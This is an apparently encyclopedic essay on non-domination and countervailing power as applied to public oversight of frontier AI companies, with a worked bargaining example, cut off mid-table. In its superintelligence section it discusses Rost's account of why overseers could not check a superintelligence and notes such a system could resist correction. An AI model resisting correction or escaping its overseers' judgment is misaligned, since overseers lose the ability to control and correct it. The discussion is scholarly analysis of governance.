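# Non-domination and countervailing power: AI companies and the governments that oversee them

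## What domination and countervailing power mean

Non-domination is the idea in political philosophy that people are free when nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop it in recent decades, drawing on Roman and later republican sources. Countervailing power is an idea from economics about how strong companies come to face strong customers and strong unions in negotiations. The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term in 1952.

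The ideas of domination and countervailing power both bear on who should control advanced AI. A few frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, decide what to build, when to release it and who may use it for what. Governments could oversee those decisions. Public oversight here means the legal power of a public body to inspect what an AI company does, set conditions on it or block it. Such an overseer might make people freer, or it might become another power for them to fear.

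Some of the people who run these companies share the worry about private power. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the ‘overnight’ and accidental…*, reported a podcast interview in which the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, attributed the rise of a few companies and their leaders partly to chance. Someone uneasy about this power might fear that the companies will use it badly, or resent how rich it makes them. Pettit's theory instead concerns the fact that they hold the power at all.

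### Domination

Pettit's definition, as given in Swan (2003), *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, is that one party dominates another to the extent that it has a capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other can make. Pettit (2010), *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese translation of a 1996 essay, explains most of what these three conditions mean.

To interfere with someone is to try, more or less intentionally, to make their choice situation worse. Physical obstruction, threats, punishment and manipulation all count, but accidents, bribes and rewards do not. Interference need not be wrong. A shopkeeper who deliberately undercuts a rival to take his customers interferes with him, even where everyone accepts this as fair business. Refusing to act can also count, depending on what the other person could normally expect. Pettit's example is a pharmacist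 who, for no good reason, refuses to sell an urgently needed medicine or will sell it only on extortionate terms. The capacity to interfere must also be ready for use. Swan adds that it means more than physical ability, since almost anyone could shove the person next to them. A dominator holds a position of power or authority that lets them exploit someone's vulnerability.

"Arbitrary" is the condition that causes the most confusion. In the 1996 essay, Pettit wrote that the dominator can interfere with impunity and at will, meaning that the dominator can act on a whim, faces no penalty and owes nobody a justification. The word does not mean random, since a slave who can predict his master's every mood still lives under arbitrary power, and it does not simply mean unjust. Pettit later came to prefer "uncontrolled", which is clearer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*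 treats this as a change of wording and not of view. Much of the argument about AI oversight depends on what it takes to bring power under control.

The last condition, "certain choices", means that domination can vary in scope as well as degree. An employer may dominate a worker on the shop floor but not at home.

The standard illustration of domination is a slave master who is kind. The law lets him treat his slaves however he likes, and he happens to leave them alone, but nothing protects them if his temper changes. Because they know this, they have every reason to study his moods and stay on his good side. Swan emphasizes that a dominator can shape what people do without ever interfering, because they hold themselves back out of fear. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares this to an employer whom the law allows to fire staff at will. Even if the employer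 is indulgent, the staff can do as they wish only while that goodwill lasts.

The rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous in 1958, is freedom as non-interference: people are free to the extent that nobody actually interferes with their choices. This is probably the more familiar view, but it gives implausible results in the case of the kindly master. It implies that his slaves are freer than a cruel master's, and that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at flattering his master. Berlin pictured free choice as a row of open doors. Pettit replies that open doors give people little freedom if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will.

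Interference can also occur without domination. Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast while their ship passed the Sirens, and they kept him there when he begged for release. On Swan's reading, even this severe interference took no freedom from him, because the sailors were faithfully serving an interest he had declared himself. The distinction matters for regulation. If freedom is non-interference, every law reduces it, so a new rule for AI companies starts with a loss to make up for. On the non-domination view, a law that the state makes and applies in a non-arbitrary way doesn't reduce freedom, and it may increase it by weakening a private master.

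Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference, which means being confident that nobody will in fact interfere with you. Republicans answer that an exceptionally gentle master can provide that confidence and still be a master. They want to limit the master's power, which improving his character does not do. The same distinction applies to AI companies. Angelo also reports that Amodei and Anthropic's six other cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth because they fear what concentrated fortunes could do to society. The pledge may well be sincere and do a lot of good, but it does not limit what the company can decide about its models.

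The definition may be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) covers what Keith Dowding calls the coalition problem, which is that some set of other people could always band together to stop any given person from acting. If that possibility is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, and calling someone dominated is no longer a meaningful complaint. Pettit and Christian List responded by requiring a dominating group to be organised well enough to act as a single agent. A company easily meets that requirement. Several competing AI companies do not become a single agent merely because they could agree to shut somebody out, though an actual agreement would change that.

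Some philosophers think that systems, as well as agents, can dominate people. In the case closest to AI, warehouse software assigns workloads and cuts the hours of workers who fall behind, and the workers typically have no way to contest its decisions. Pettit and those who follow him would look for the people or companies that wield power through the software. That approach seems more useful for questions about oversight, since a company has managers who can answer for a decision.

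### Private and public domination

Roman republicans distinguished domination by private parties, *dominium*, from domination by the state, *imperium*. Pettit's definition covers both because it doesn't depend on who holds the power. The public counterpart of the kindly master is an empire that rarely interferes with its colonists but gives them no political rights. In 1769, Joseph Priestley thought the American colonies were in this position. He argued that a parliament with the power to make them pay one penny could use the same power to take their last.

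So the theory gives reason to worry about both companies and the state. Pettit thinks people need the state, since without law the weak have little protection against private masters. But he writes that a state strong enough to protect people from domination is likely to be strong enough to dominate them itself. One danger, described in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism* (2003), is that a faction gains control of what the state does and becomes the master of everyone outside it.

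Suppose a minister could, for any reason or none, order an AI company to cut off a newspaper or change what its model tells people about the government. This would be public domination of the journalists and their readers from the day the minister acquired the power, even if the minister never used it. An AI company that can cut off the same newspaper at will dominates the journalists privately, so transferring the decision from one to the other would not free them.

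In his 1996 essay, Pettit writes that a dominator may be a corporate body, but the dominated party must be a person or a group of persons, which excludes a corporation as such. A regulator that restricts an AI company therefore makes people less free only through the power it has over them, including the company's staff, owners and users.

### Countervailing power

Economics textbooks relied on competition among sellers to protect buyers, yet by the middle of the twentieth century a few giant firms accounted for much of American industry, and they did not exploit people as badly as monopoly theory would predict. *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints Galbraith's 1952 explanation that private economic power tends to create an opposing power among the people subject to it, who gain by organising against it. His clearest case is the trade union. As late as the early 1920s, American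 steel companies worked their men twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, and in Galbraith's view the companies' power did more to create the steelworkers' union than any organiser's talents. His other case is the chain store. A big food company can dictate its price to a corner shop, but a national grocery chain buys so much that it can insist on a discount. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) uses this example to define the term. Galbraith stood by both cases in a later introduction to *American Capitalism*, where the idea first appeared, though economists have argued ever since about whether any of the discount reaches shoppers.

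Pettit offers a standard for judging power, under which a relationship fails if one side can interfere with the other unchecked. Galbraith makes a causal claim about how countervailing power arises, which evidence could show to be true of steel and false of software. Someone could accept Pettit's standard and think Galbraith far too optimistic about how often this happens, or accept Galbraith's account of wages and prices and have no interest in domination.

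The two ideas can also lead to different conclusions about the same case. When the grocery chain wins its discount, it restrains the food company in the way Galbraith describes. Pettit would still ask how this affects the shopper, who now deals with a powerful chain. The difference could be larger with AI. A large bank may be able to negotiate terms that suit it with an AI company, while the people whose loan applications the model scores have no part in the negotiation.

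Galbraith and Pettit also differ on the role of law. Looking back on his thesis, Galbraith described the answer to monopoly as less and less the rule of law and more and more the pressure of opposing bargaining power. Pettit thinks freedom among citizens depends on law, but the laws he recommends against private domination include those that allow workers to unionise. On unions the two theories fit together rather well, because Pettit gives a reason to want the countervailing power that Galbraith describes.

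### What AI companies decide, and who could oversee them

A few developers in the United States and China lead AI development. Laws regulate some of what they do, more so in the European Union than in most places, but within wide limits the developers decide the following matters themselves.

- They choose when to release a model or product, and whether to release it at all. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, with plug-ins for industries such as sales and finance, and according to Angelo the release set off a trillion-dollar sell-off in software stocks.
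- They design the safeguards: which dangers to test for, what test result would be bad enough to hold a model back, which requests the model should refuse.
- They write the terms of use. These settle, for instance, whether a customer may use the model for weapons work, surveillance or political campaigning, and the company can suspend customers who break them.
- They control access, which includes the price, the countries they serve and whether outsiders can download the model. A company can also retire an old model on which other people have built their products.
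- They shape the model's values. Somebody has to decide what it treats as settled and what as disputed, and whose instructions prevail when the user wants one thing and the business deploying the model wants another.

Not all of this is domination in Pettit's sense. The February sell-off hurt owners of software stocks, but his definition of interference excludes losses that are unintended side effects. Much the same is true of the risk to the public when a company tests its models carelessly. The case for overseeing release and safeguards therefore has to rest more on safety than on non-domination.

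A company's control over terms of use and access is closer to the kindly master's power. Pettit's list of resources that give one person power over another includes technical advantage and being the only doctor in the area. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model is in something like the position of that doctor's patients. If the company can withdraw the model at will, the hospital's staff have reason to keep the company happy. A casual user who can easily switch to another chatbot has much less to fear.

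Model values are the hardest to judge. Pettit counts deceptively shaping people's beliefs and desires as interference, and he notes that manipulation is usually covert. A company whose model answers millions of questions a day has some capacity to manipulate its users this way, even if it never has and never intends to, and they could not easily tell if it did.

Several kinds of public body could oversee these decisions, each with different powers. A legislature can write duties into law. A specialist regulator can then inspect companies and enforce those duties, as the European Commission's AI Office does for general-purpose models. State testing institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, can examine what a model can do, but they depend on other bodies to act on their findings. Consumer-protection and competition authorities can reach AI companies through general laws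 that aren't specific to AI. Courts can hear complaints against both the companies and the regulators. Government departments also buy AI systems for their own use. A department with a large contract is a strong buyer in Galbraith's sense, but it is also part of a state that can punish a supplier in ways a grocery chain cannot.

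## The case that public oversight reduces private domination

Republicans can support public oversight of AI companies for much the same reason they support labour law. A law against unfair dismissal reduces an employer's power over staff, even if the employer never meant to use it. If an AI company has similar power over people who depend on its models, a law that makes the company give reasons and answer to a court should make those people freer. But the officials who enforce such a law also have power over people, so the argument only works if the public can control the officials. Much of Pettit's later work is about how that could happen.

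### How power comes under control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only with at least twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to hand them over, he interferes with her choice, but his power over her is not arbitrary because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her for what he does.

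Pettit thinks a state's power over its citizens can be like Bob's power over Andrea. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argued that the state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control equally over those in power. One difficulty is that Andrea controls Bob on her own, whereas a citizen shares control of the state with millions of people who may disagree with her. Pettit replies that nobody can reasonably resent sharing control with others on equal terms.

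In his 2024 restatement, Pettit describes three kinds of control that citizens need. Disciplinary control limits what officials can do. It comes from the rule of law, checks and balances, entrenched rights, and a requirement that officials justify decisions by considerations that all sides accept as relevant. Contestatory control lets people challenge particular decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. This requires information, so Pettit wants independent media and bodies such as a statistics bureau. Selectional control is control over who governs, mostly through elections.

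For bodies with a narrow brief, such as courts or the committee that sets interest rates, he prefers appointment to election, under conditions of transparency and accountability, because elected officials would have reason to please the faction that elected them. An AI regulator fits this description fairly well. Its discretion would not make it arbitrary if it had to answer for how it used that discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, to which Congress has delegated wide discretion to pursue commonly known goals.

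Pettit offers two rough tests of whether all this is working. The eyeball test covers relations among citizens. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power over them. The test depends on their reasons, not their feelings, so a defiant person who has good reason to be afraid still fails it. It doesn't require equal wealth. An AI executive can be vastly richer than a newspaper editor without dominating her, as long as the money does not let him interfere with her basic liberties, which on Pettit's list include speech, association and the freedom to change jobs. He adds that the list depends partly on a society's technology, so access to AI models could plausibly become something people need to exercise their basic liberties.

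The tough-luck test covers relations between citizens and the state. Every law disappoints somebody, and a state passes the test if those people have reason to think that they were merely unlucky and that the decision doesn't reflect a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. Suppose a regulator delays a company's new model and the company's staff think the decision is wrong. They could put the delay down to bad luck if the regulator published its reasons, held competitors to the same standard and allowed an appeal, but not if it had approved a rival's model on weaker evidence because the minister liked the rival's owner.

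How close any real state comes to passing the test is a separate question. Thomas Simpson has also argued that the kind of popular control Pettit wants would itself dominate individuals.

The same 2024 chapter sorts the laws that protect people from private domination, and a regulator enforces only some of them. Criminal law forbids everyone from interfering with others in certain ways. Contract law and the law of civil wrongs let people sue. Other laws give people in vulnerable positions, such as workers and consumers, rights or ways to defend themselves, such as class actions. For AI, this could mean a ban on deliberately deceptive models, a right to sue over one, a guaranteed notice period for customers who can't easily switch, and collective lawsuits by users. Someone wary of a powerful AI regulator could still support most of these measures.

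### Whether following rules is enough

Pettit thinks that the people subject to a power must have some control over it. The political theorist Frank Lovett has defended a less demanding view in several works, including *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows the rules, even if the people subject to the rules had no say in them.

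Lovett imagines a society in which one group has unconstrained power over the others. The weaker groups can't challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will still favour it. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. He even said that Jim Crow and South African apartheid might have ceased to be systems of domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though they would have remained oppressive for other reasons.

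This is hard to accept as an account of freedom. A black South African under a perfectly rule-bound apartheid would still have lived at the mercy of white voters, who could change the rules whenever they liked. But Lovett is right that rules can make a difference before the people subject to them have any say. If a law still lets a master put his servant in the stocks but no longer lets him whip her, she depends less on his temper than she did before.

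Suppose the leading AI companies jointly wrote and published rules on when they may cut off a customer, and gave an independent arbitrator the power to enforce them. Customers would be freer than before on Lovett's view, but on Pettit's they would still live under rules the companies made. Pettit's view seems the better guide to what oversight should eventually achieve, though Lovett's seems more useful for judging whether a modest reform is worth having.

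The two views agree that rules a company can rewrite when they become inconvenient do not reduce domination. Lovett requires constraints that would hold up under a wide range of changed circumstances, and he denies that self-regulation by the powerful can reduce domination at all.

### Applications to digital technology

Philosophers have applied these ideas mostly to social media. Aytac's *Digital Domination* mainly argues that a private company can dominate people in their role as citizens. Twitter once suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston nonprofit, after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. Aytac thinks it doesn't matter here whether moderators get such cases right. People need to reach the public in order to contest what their government does, and a few companies decide who can do so on the largest platforms. This is awkward for Pettit, who relies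 on the state to control private power. If companies can weaken the public's control over the state, the state may struggle to control the companies.

Aytac argues that social media companies may dominate ordinary people even if social media has given those people far more of a voice than they had before. Aytac compares this to a loan, which gives the borrower more options but may still leave the borrower dominated by the creditor.

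It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier AI companies. People find it hard to leave a large platform because their audience stays behind, whereas someone who switches chatbots loses no audience. A different part of Aytac's argument applies better. By ranking posts, companies make some ways of arguing easier than others, and Aytac would call this domination even if they ranked posts to encourage politeness. A company that decides how its model answers political questions may have a comparable power, whichever way it steers the answers. Aytac's evidence is about feeds, however, so it doesn't show whether chatbots influence public debate as much.

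Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, a different work with the same main title, separates domination of individuals from domination of political communities. In one of his individual cases, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. This case is weak because nobody at the advertising company is trying to spoil the surprise, and an accident does not count as interference. The experiment that Facebook helped researchers run on its news feed is more worrying. The researchers showed people more positive or more negative posts, and people's own posts shifted in the same direction.

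Hamilton's political cases include X, which complied with demands from Turkey's leadership to censor some content before an important election. The people affected had no authority over the executives who made that decision. The case closest to frontier AI concerns Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI blocked his access to stop the bid. Hamilton accepts that barring an AI from running for office may well be reasonable, but he objects that a company made the decision and voters had no way to hold it to account. In this case a frontier company did intervene in an election, but it acted against a single customer who was hardly typical of the people who depend on its models.

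Hamilton also has a good reply to the claim that anyone can opt out. Leaving has drawbacks, and someone who deletes every account still lives under politicians and laws that the algorithms may have influenced, because other people elected the politicians who passed those laws. The same would be true of someone who never used a chatbot in a country where most voters did.

Hamilton disagrees with Jamie Susskind, whose book *The Digital Republic* (2022) is the fullest republican treatment of digital technology. According to Hamilton, Susskind wants algorithms to be technically sound and consistent with the community's democratically determined moral standards, and leaves this mainly to national governments. Hamilton objects that a community's standards can violate the liberty of some of its members, and that national regulators are too weak to control multinational companies, so he favors supranational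 institutions like the European Union. He seems right about the weakness of most national regulators, because the leading developers are in two countries, so every other government has to deal with companies based abroad. But a supranational regulator would be further from any citizen's control, which would make Pettit's standard harder to meet.

Hamilton and Susskind write mostly about platforms. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, examines AI systems in health care, finance, the courts and public administration. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who doesn't get the care they need, for instance, may be unable to find a job. Maas argues that explaining an AI system's decisions is not enough to bring them under control. A dictator could explain in detail when and why he will interfere with his subjects, but they still couldn't stop him.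 Consultation has the same defect if developers can ignore what people tell them. Maas says citizens need "participation teeth", meaning laws that would let them force developers and deployers to take their input into account.

The argument about explanation is convincing, and it counts against oversight that consists only of transparency reports. The broader claim that all citizens of modern digital societies are dominated is less convincing. Many of the harms Maas has in mind come from biased algorithms, and a biased result is often a mistake that nobody intended. Maas also treats an AI system, its developer and its deployer as one side of the relationship. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a small firm that built it on a frontier company's model, the patient deals directly with the hospital, and both the hospital and the small firm stand between the patient and the frontier company.

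### A newspaper that depends on one model

Suppose a newspaper is investigating a company whose model it uses to search its archives, transcribe interviews and translate documents. The company can change or withdraw the model at any time, and moving to another would take the newspaper months. The people who work at the newspaper can be dominated, although the newspaper itself, as a corporation, can't.

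Pettit's first condition is that the company can interfere in the journalists' choices. It could do so in any of the ways Pettit distinguishes. Withdrawing the model would remove the option of finishing the investigation on time. Raising the price would replace that option with a more expensive one. Quietly adjusting the model to overlook documents about the company would mislead the journalists about what their archive contains. The condition is met even if the company retires models only to save money and the trouble this causes customers is a side effect, because the company could use the same power to retaliate.

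The second condition, that the power is arbitrary, depends on the contract and the law behind it. If the contract lets the company end the service for any reason and no law prevents it, the journalists depend on the company's goodwill. If the contract requires a year's notice and a court would enforce that, the company has little power over this year's reporting. Unannounced changes are harder to control, because the journalists can't challenge a change they haven't noticed. A right of appeal would do little for them unless the company also had to disclose changes.

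The third condition limits the complaint to certain choices. The company has no power over most of what the journalists do. Its power over the rest shrinks as other models become easier to substitute, so some people would rely on competition instead of public oversight. But deciding what to print about a powerful company is an exercise of free speech, which is high on Pettit's list of basic liberties. If the editor has reason to soften the story, she fails the eyeball test.

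A sudden withdrawal would probably be even worse for a hospital, since patients could suffer. But hospitals rarely do things that an AI company would want to punish. The company's power would be less visible, perhaps affecting the price the hospital agrees to pay at renewal or whether its doctors publicly report the model's errors.

A law could require companies to announce changes and give reasons for withdrawing a model from a dependent customer, and could let the customer appeal quickly to an independent tribunal. Companies could still retire old models, but they would find it much harder to use retirement as a punishment. The journalists would be freer, and no official would gain the power to decide who gets the model. The example supports only this limited kind of oversight, not government approval of new models before release.

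### Charters and good intentions

AI companies might reply that they have already bound themselves. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its model Claude, last revised in early 2026. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall (2026) called the document thoughtful but said it isn't a constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time.

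Hall, a political economist, compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press. Nothing bound Frederick's successors to his values, and Hall says a company's values might not survive a stock-market listing, a takeover or a change of leadership. He contrasts this with England after 1688. Before then, the Crown often broke the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it high interest. Afterwards, it could not change taxes or loan terms without Parliament, which could also threaten to remove the king. Hall argues that Parliament gave the Crown a reason to keep its word, whatever the king's character.

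Anthropic's defenders could answer that the constitution is more than a statement of intent, because the company trains Claude to follow it, and a model that refuses to help with a power grab could obstruct one. Pettit allows that an internal constraint can reduce domination, but only if it disables the person who has it, as a deep-seated neurosis does. Training might conceivably disable a model in this way, but it doesn't disable the company, which, as Hall points out, can retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical.

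Hall wants a constitution for the company itself. It would specify how capable a model must be before an outside body has to approve it, whether employees can halt a release, who can inspect the model and the company's internal deliberations, and what happens when they find something wrong. As a first step, he proposes an external board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to safety evaluations. A vote of the board or a petition by employees could delay a release by 90 days.

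Hall thinks the enforcer need not be a government. A contract could empower a trust or an insurer, provided that the company can't dismiss it or rewrite the contract alone. He cites the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's content decisions, as a working example. Aytac is more critical of the board because its existence and functioning still depend on the goodwill of corporate executives. Hall has the stronger case if the company really can't change the contract alone. Even then, the company and the trustees could agree to change it, and users would have no say. This arrangement could satisfy Lovett, but Pettit would require some public law to back it.

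### Whether domination is only probable interference

Two defenders of freedom as non-interference, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, share Paley's suspicion that republicans haven't found a separate kind of unfreedom. On their view, a master's power reduces freedom to the extent that he is likely to use it. So if a company is very unlikely to cut off a newspaper, its power to do so reduces the journalists' freedom very little.

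This position is subtler than Berlin's. Pettit explains in a note that its defenders look at a person's overall freedom, which includes the combinations of options open to them. A slave who flatters his master may be able to go to market, but he can't insult his master and then go to market. Likewise, if the company would probably retaliate, the journalists can publish their story or keep the model, but not both. Carter and Kramer can therefore explain why people who censor themselves are less free, even if nobody ever interferes with them.

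Critics such as Kramer disagree with republicans about people who have power but are very unlikely to use it. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never does. If he dominates them, then strong people everywhere dominate weak ones, and the idea of domination becomes trivial. Republicans can answer that he dominates them only if he could attack them with impunity, which the law normally prevents. Kramer could reply that the law only makes an attack less likely, and that likelihood is what he thinks matters.

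Carter and Kramer seem to have a point here. Pettit himself now writes that domination varies with how difficult or dangerous it is to interfere, and even with how agreeable the dominator finds interfering, which brings the dominator's character back into the account. But republicans can still say that it matters why interference is unlikely. If the newspaper is safe only because of the current chief executive's character, it could lose that safety when he leaves, and the journalists are badly placed to judge how likely that is. They can read a law that protects them, rely on it in court and campaign to keep it.

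In practice, both views support legal protection wherever retaliation is a real possibility, but they differ on how to treat a company with a long record of fair dealing. Carter and Kramer's view would give a regulator reason to spend its time elsewhere, which is probably good advice for an agency with a small budget.

### Whether automation could reduce domination

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that algorithms may protect people from domination better than human rulers do. As Hamilton summarises their reasons, algorithms have no will of their own and so can't dominate anyone, they apply laws without needing an official's discretion, and they avoid biases from an official's mood, hunger or pride.

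The first reason is weak by itself, because whoever controls an algorithm does have a will. The third is odd as a republican argument. A judge who is harsher before lunch is unfair, but a master whose moods never affect his decisions still dominates the people under him. The second reason is the best, especially for anyone who agrees with Lovett. When a program calculates a welfare payment from published rules, there is no official to flatter. This applies much less to a general-purpose AI model, because it has to interpret its instructions, and the company that trained it can change how it does so.

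Sparks and Jayaram accept most of this. They claim only that automated rule could reduce domination if the people's representatives introduce it and citizens can challenge its decisions before another system or a human authority. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, for example, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that the algorithm doesn't simply carry out its creators' will. These conditions make their argument a case for public oversight. A government that ran its benefits system on a frontier company's model would need some control over that company to meet them.

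### When overseers cannot follow what they oversee

All of this assumes that people can understand a decision well enough to challenge it. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, might make decisions that they can't understand. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that even a friendly one would dominate us, an argument that Luck (2024) sets out and replies to in *Freedom, AI and God*. A friendly superintelligence might treat people well and even ask them what they want. But citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that won't listen, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would be like well-kept pets. Sparrow thinks they would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such an AI. So on his view we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

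Luck replies that the same reasoning would give us grounds to hope that God does not exist, because God could also interfere with us at will and we could not overthrow God. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject one of the argument's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want as much freedom as possible. In one of Luck's examples, AI has made humanity rich and corrupt, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that stops them dominates them, but the outcome is better than if it had no power to stop them. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children because children could not get adequate care without it.

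On this reply, a friendly superintelligence would still dominate us, and the only dispute is how bad that would be. The reply shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, which few republicans need to deny. But the AI in the example is assumed to be right, and people deciding whether to build such a system would have no such assurance. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power. The case of parents is less reassuring than it looks, because a court can take a child away from abusive parents and most children grow up. An argument for trusting a perfectly wise and benevolent ruler also gives little reason to trust a company with ordinary human managers.

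Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether institutions could keep a superintelligence under control. He imagines one with a limited public role, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Humans can override or dissolve it, its mandate needs periodic renewal, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost takes six conditions that people normally expect unelected institutions to meet, tests each on a real institution, and then applies them to this arrangement.

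| Condition | Real institution | What goes wrong with a superintelligence | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Citizens can't follow the reasons for its decisions | New theory |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | Citizens can't effectively contest its decisions | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | Its role keeps growing because it outperforms everyone else | Better institutional design |
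| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on a single system | Better institutional design |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations or performance | Mainly technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Emergency powers, as in ancient Rome | It could resist correction if it wanted to | Mainly technical progress |

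Rost regards the first four failures as structural, meaning they would occur however people built the system. His most useful point is that the failures are connected. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, every check depends on whether the overseers can judge what it is doing, so if they can't, all the checks fail together.

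A critic might say that the result is circular, since Rost takes standards that require citizens to understand their rulers and applies them to a ruler he defines as beyond their understanding. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for real institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and sentencing algorithms doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that not everything fails the standards, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because the superintelligence fails on legitimacy and non-domination more or less by definition. Rost's better answer is that the superintelligence's failures are evidence that theories like Pettit's have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar abilities.

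Overseeing an AI company is much easier, because its managers are human and a regulator can question them under oath and read their emails. But Rost expects checks to weaken together wherever AI systems advance beyond the tools for interpreting them. If a company's own engineers can't tell why a model treats some users worse than others, they can't give a regulator an explanation it can check, and the users have little evidence to take to a tribunal. A regulator therefore needs technical staff and access to the models, as well as legal powers, to give the people it protects any real control.

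## The case for strengthening the parties opposite AI firms

Regulators can check an AI company's power, but so could its customers, the workers its models affect and the people whose writing it trains on. If these groups were strong enough, they might bargain for better terms without any official deciding what those terms should be. In 1952 Galbraith thought much of the American economy already worked this way, and he wanted the government to encourage it.

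### How Galbraith thought power restrains power

In a competitive market, a nineteenth-century textile manufacturer who overcharged lost customers to rivals who didn't, and if all the manufacturers raised their prices, the high profits drew in new firms. Galbraith thought this no longer worked in industries with a few giant firms, because newcomers found it very hard to enter and the existing firms had accepted a convention against competing on price. So he looked for restraint on the other side of the market, among customers and suppliers.

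Galbraith argued that original power gives the people who face it two reasons to organise. They need protection from it, and they can win a share of the company's monopoly profits. American unions were strongest in cars, steel, rubber and other industries with powerful corporations. They were almost absent from agriculture, where the typical farmer had no power over his workers and no monopoly profit to share. California's large farms did have such power, and farm workers there kept trying to organise. Galbraith conceded that coal miners and clothing workers had built strong unions even though their employers were weak.

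A big retailer can put pressure on a manufacturer by starting to make the product itself, offering all its business to one supplier in return for a lower price, or keeping suppliers uncertain about where its next orders will go. A bank that buys AI has similar options, since it can adapt a model of its own or move work between two developers, but an individual chatbot subscriber can do little except cancel.

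Galbraith acknowledged that countervailing power fails to arise in some industries, and several of these resemble the AI industry. Car and oil companies avoided strong retailers by controlling distribution to the consumer. AI companies also sell directly to the public, and Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes technology companies that own the cloud service, the model and the office software through which people use it. House builders were so small that they paid high prices for materials however hard they competed with one another. Small software firms that build on a frontier model are in much the same position.

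Countervailing power also stops working when demand outruns supply. A seller with more customers than it can serve has no reason to give in to any of them. In such a market, employers and unions do best by agreeing on a raise and passing the cost on to the public. Even large customers would therefore find it hard to bargain with an AI company short of computing capacity.

Weak groups often can't organise without help, so Galbraith saw helping them as a task of government. O'Connor, in *Postwar Liberalism and “American Capitalism”*, quotes his view that this had become perhaps the federal government's main domestic job in peacetime. On O'Connor's reading, the government helps the weaker side to organise and then leaves the two sides to make their own deals, rather than acting as the countervailing power itself.

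For AI, this would mean that officials decide who may bargain with a company, not what it may release. That should appeal to anyone worried about public domination, but choosing who may bargain is still a considerable power, and a government could use it to favour its friends.

### Whether two strong parties protect anyone else

The economist George Stigler raised the best-known objection to Galbraith's theory of countervailing power in a paper presented at the American Economic Association's December 1953 meeting and published the next year. His central complaint was that Galbraith had never explained why two strong parties would eliminate monopoly profits when they could divide them differently. *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile Marxist review of Galbraith's book, quotes this complaint.

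An example shows when Stigler is right. One AI company supplies its model to one reseller, which builds it into a product for the public. Each unit costs the AI company 20 to supply, and the reseller has no other costs. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the retail price and Q is the number of units sold, so the public buys 20 units at a price of 80, or 40 at a price of 60.

Suppose first that the contract sets only a per-unit wholesale price, w. The reseller's profit is (100 − Q − w)Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2, so it charges the public (100 + w)/2. A supplier that can dictate the wholesale price therefore maximises (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which gives w = 60 and a retail price of 80. The retail price is high because each firm adds its own markup. A reseller strong enough to force the wholesale price down to 20 would charge 60 and sell twice as much. The public gains, as Galbraith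 expected, even though the reseller is also a monopolist.

Now suppose the contract has a fixed fee plus a price of 20 per unit. The fee doesn't depend on sales, so the reseller still does best by charging 60. Together the firms make 1,600, the most they can, and bargaining over the fee only determines how they split it.

| Contract | Stronger party | Wholesale price per unit | Retail price | Supplier's profit | Reseller's profit |
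|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price only | Supplier | 60 | 80 | 800 | 400 |
| Wholesale price only | Reseller | 20 | 60 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Fixed fee plus price at cost | Supplier | 20 | 60 | 1,600 | 0 |
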